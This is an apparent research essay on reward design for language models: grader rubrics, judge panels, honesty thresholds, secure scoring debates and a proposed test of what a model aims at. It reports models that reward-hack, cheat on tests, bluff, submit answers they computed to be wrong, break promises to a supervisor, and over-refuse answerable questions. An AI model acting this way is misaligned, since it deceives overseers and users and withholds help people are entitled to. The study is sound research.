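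A panel can also reach opposite verdicts depending on whether it is given the rubric. With the rubric, the three models preferred the model trained with the strong grader to the original model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. They rated the trained model's answers as more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much longer than necessary. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded answers for including something, and only about 9% depended on their being correct or leaving something out.

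HealthBench has a milder form of the same imbalance, with 76% of its weight on including things. The model trained with the strong grader steadily improved its HealthBench scores, although the judges without a rubric thought it had become worse. Keeping HealthBench out of training prevented the model from learning its particular questions, but the model could still earn points both in training and on HealthBench by habitually adding more material.

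A gap between the training grader's score and the panel's is therefore useful evidence that something has gone wrong, but the absence of a gap doesn't show that the answers are true. The proof by Moya and colleagues applies to the panel too, because the panel's verdicts alone can't reveal an error that all three members accept. A developer could have experts investigate a random sample of the answers that the whole panel accepted, or use forecasting questions, whose answers can be checked against later events. If the experts were reliable and found no errors in 300 sampled answers, probably fewer than 1% of the answers the panel accepts on questions of that kind would be wrong.

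## Whether a score that tracks truth teaches a model to aim at truth

If reliable experts checked every practice answer, so that the score always matched the truth, a model that learned to score well would give true answers to the practice questions. Its answers to other questions would depend on what, if anything, it had learned to aim at, and a perfect practice score wouldn't show what that was.

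### Three aims with the same score

Suppose a model is trained on 1,000 practice questions with a flawless answer key. For each question, a program compares the model's answer with the label stored in the key and records a 1 if they match. The model could earn all 1,000 points by trying to give the correct answer, match the label, or get a 1 recorded. Its answers and scores would be identical in all three cases, so training would reinforce the three aims equally.

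The aims lead to different behavior when the labels or the scoring program contain errors. If some labels are wrong and the model can tell which, aiming at the label scores higher than aiming at the correct answer, as in the earlier example of a flawed answer key. If a fault in the program records a 1 for every blank answer, a model that aims at the recorded number could leave every answer blank. Rubi and Johannes call this problem underspecification, because several ways of answering fit the training data equally well but give different results elsewhere.

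The usual remedy is to add practice cases in which the aims lead to different answers, as audits do for aiming at the correct answer and aiming at the label. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this may fail against a model that aims at whatever its grader rewards. Training acts only through the recorded score, so a model that correctly predicts what will raise the score is never penalized for aiming at it. A developer can only hope that aiming at the correct answer is easier to learn.

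### Dai, Turner and Hubinger on secure scoring

In the post *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Wei Dai originally proposed to rule out tampering by computing the score securely. Alex Turner objected that the oracle might still hack the machine that computed the score, and that making the machine hard to hack still leaves "a system that is looking for ways to hurt you".

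Paul Christiano replied that gradient descent wouldn't push a model towards tampering. A model that gave itself a perfect score would stop being updated, but so would a model that interfered with training in any other way. Christiano thought the real problem was inner alignment, which is whether the model learns the objective it was trained on.

Dai then applied this to an oracle. One possible model minimizes the actual distance between its answer and the label, while another minimizes the distance that the machine reports. Only the second's objective could be met by hacking the machine. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so a developer would need another way to tell them apart, such as examining their internals.

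Dai soon noticed that the first model could be dangerous too, because it could reduce the actual distance by changing the label to match its answer. The developer would need a model that answers as though it couldn't affect the label, even when it could. Dai called such a model "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Rubi and Johannes later named a similar property consequence-blindness. They consider it ideal for safety but unlikely to arise by default, and they know of no training method that makes it more likely.

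Evan Hubinger and Dai discussed whether an oracle would be myopic, meaning that it cares only about the current question. Hubinger thought a model might care about later questions even if training never rewarded it for doing so, because an aim with no cutoff may be simpler to learn. Dai expected gradient descent to correct this. Hubinger answered that models trained by reinforcement learning already value later steps within an episode, and might naturally value steps beyond its end too. Dai replied that an oracle need not have later steps to value.

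They didn't settle that point. But Dai did accept that secure scoring, while it makes tampering harder, leaves open what the model aims at.

### Habits instead of aims

A model may also have no aim of this kind. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2022 argument by Turner that a model can reliably earn high reward without any concept of reward. On this view, training strengthens whatever habits led to high-scoring answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their research, gives the example of a model that cheats on programming tasks by always marking difficult tests to be skipped. This habit can earn points even if the model never reasons about how its work is scored.

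In Yue and Vance's experiments, models trained with strict AI judges learned to say "I don't know" when asked for the capitals of former states, which fits this view. A model that had learned to predict its judge should still have named the capitals that the judge would accept, but Llama-3.1-8B refused 62–95% of them, depending on the judge. One judge also rejected 46% of the model's correct answers about present-day capitals, but the model trained with it refused only 5% of those.

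The model had learned a rule about a kind of question, and the rule was broader than the judge's verdicts. It could still name most of the capitals it had refused to give, and got about 95% of them right when the researchers blocked the words "I don't know".

Even an answer key, the best case, taught these models little about which of their answers were true. Yue and Vance found that models trained with the key scored, on average, 0.8 points lower on a 100-point scale than untrained models that wrote 32 answers to each question and abstained where the answers agreed least. The trained models had learned to act on their own uncertainty without 32 attempts, which is useful. But the knowledge in the key, or in the best-informed judges, corrected only about one new answer in a hundred.

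These models were small and gave short answers, so they had little opportunity to reason about a grader. A larger model that reasons at length could learn an aim as well as habits.

### When bluffing pays

A score can be accurate on every answer and still reward guessing. Suppose a right answer earns 1, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 on average, so guessing always scores better than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues made this point about language models in 2025. One way to discourage such guesses is to also score the model's confidence, as RLCR does.

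*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studied a harder case, in which a checker can confirm only one of two verdicts. A model reads a short program and decides whether it works. If the model answers "buggy", it must give an input on which the program fails, and the checker can test that input. If the model answers "correct", no set of tests can prove that verdict, so the model gets the reward without a check.

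Call the reward for a working counterexample *r*, the reward for answering "correct" *b*, and the model's success rate at finding counterexamples *p*. On a buggy program, the honest answer earns *pr* on average and the bluff earns *b*, so honesty pays better only if

*pr*/*b* > 1

One model's counterexamples worked 73.5% of the time. If the reward for a working counterexample (*r*) and the reward for missing a bug (*b*) were both 1, the model would earn 0.735 on average for reporting a bug and would always earn 1 for missing it. For honesty to earn more on average, *r* would have to be more than 1.36 times *b*.

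Bottman and Oblomkov tested this threshold in seven setups, using programs, logic puzzles and school mathematics. No run above the threshold ended in collapse, which they define as giving the honest verdict at most 20% of the time. Slightly below it, the result depended on whether the model could improve quickly enough. In four puzzle runs with *pr*/*b* at 0.95, honesty fell to 6–48% and then recovered to 68–85% as the model got better at supporting its honest verdicts. Four other runs rewarded honest verdicts at random, with the same average reward at the start. All four collapsed, because better evidence no longer increased the reward.

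Rewarding the honest verdict too heavily causes a different error. With *pr*/*b* at 3, two models ended up calling only 45% and 52% of correct programs correct, down from 80% and 74%.

In the mathematics setup, a right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer incurred a penalty. The model was right 70.1% of the time when it answered, so answering scores worse on average than "I don't know" once the penalty exceeds 0.701/0.299, or about 2.3. Training with a much harsher penalty led the model to say "I don't know" on problems it could often solve.

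The puzzle models that collapsed still represented the truth internally. In ten of them, a probe fitted before reinforcement learning ranked true statements above false ones 92–99% of the time. When training rewarded only verdicts with valid evidence, the models stayed 90–99.5% honest. The models had at most 3.8 billion parameters, and the results don't show that any of them aimed at the reward, because training could have just strengthened the verdict that received more of it.

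### When the model can tell the key is wrong

In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports an accidental test of whether the model would give the true answer or the labeled one. The correct answer to a geometry problem in the training data was 24, but the stored label was 48. The model repeatedly worked out 24 in its reasoning, wrote "I keep writing 48 by accident", and then submitted 48. Anthropic traced the submitted answer to a feature (a pattern in the model's activations) that was already promoting "48" while the model read the problem.

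The model matched the label, but this looks more like a memorized answer than a decision to please the grader. Anthropic later saw similar behavior in about 0.01% of training transcripts for Claude Mythos Preview. Some cases involved variable names in code, so a wrong label isn't always the cause. In most cases the model recovered and gave the output it had intended.

Other cases look more deliberate. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks they can pass only by cheating. Leading models often cheated, and stronger ones generally did so more. Taucher's *System card* (2025) quotes an example from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 in which the model concluded that a theorem it had to prove could not be true, then wrote a plausible-looking proof anyway. Neither result shows whether the model was aiming at a score or habitually producing something that looks finished.

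Højmark and colleagues designed an experiment to distinguish between these explanations. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and research papers. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other's said the reverse. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish its task without the tool.

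| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader was said to reward completion | Broke it when the grader was said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A fixed habit can't explain the late gap, because both copies started from the same model and faced the same task. The late version was already breaking its promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. In separate programming tests, the model increasingly followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers as training went on. Its preferences between authorities other than the grader changed much less.

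These versions of o3 had no safety training, and the trend was stronger on some tasks than others. Safety training may not remove the tendency permanently. *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* reports that models with safety training reasoned more about reward after further training for capabilities, but doesn't examine this in depth.

Learning to cheat can also affect behavior on unrelated tasks. In reward hacking, a model exploits flaws in its grader to score well without doing the task. Højmark and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues as evidence that training on open reward hacking increases misconduct on prompts unlike those in training. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task.

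Measurements by Højmark and colleagues support this. They compared GPT-OSS-120B with a version that Redwood Research had trained to reward-hack, using a harmless choice between two styles of code. The gap in the grader's favor was 33 points for the original and 86 for the reward-hacking version. A second reward-hacking model, based on Kimi K2.5, changed far less, so the effect isn't automatic.

### A test for the three aims

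These experiments can't separate the stored label from the recorded number, because the documents describe only what the grader rewards. A developer could separate them with questions that have a different answer for each aim:

1. Train a model with an accurate answer key.
2. Pick new questions that it always answers correctly, such as the capital of Australia.
3. Fine-tune two copies on documents about the scoring of these questions. For copy A, the documents state that the key wrongly lists Sydney, and that a fault in the program records a point only for Melbourne. For copy B, swap the two cities.
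4. Have a user ask for the true answer, and don't train on the replies.

| What the model learned | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| To aim at the correct answer | Canberra | Canberra |
| To aim at the stored label | Sydney | Melbourne |
| To aim at the recorded number | Melbourne | Sydney |
| To repeat a familiar answer | Canberra | Canberra |

Swapping the cities controls for the possibility that the model favors one of them simply because it has read so much about it. The developer should also ask the model for Australia's capital in conversations unrelated to scoring, in case the documents have changed what it believes.

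A model could answer "Canberra" because it aims at truth or out of habit, so the developer also needs questions like the geometry problem, where training rewarded 48 but the model can work out that the answer is 24. One copy's documents would state that the answer key still lists 48, and the other copy's documents would state that someone has corrected it to 24. A model that aims at truth should answer 24 in both copies, and one that repeats a habit should answer 48 in both. Only a model that aims at the label or the recorded number should change its answer.

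A model might also recognize that it is being tested. When Højmark and colleagues stated the grader's preference in the prompt, some models treated the statement as a trap and sided with the user or developer instead. Putting the information in documents makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. A model that aims at the recorded number might answer Canberra if it suspects that the real evaluator rewards honesty. Answering Canberra is therefore weaker evidence that a model aims at truth than answering Melbourne in copy A and Sydney in copy B would be that it aims at the number.
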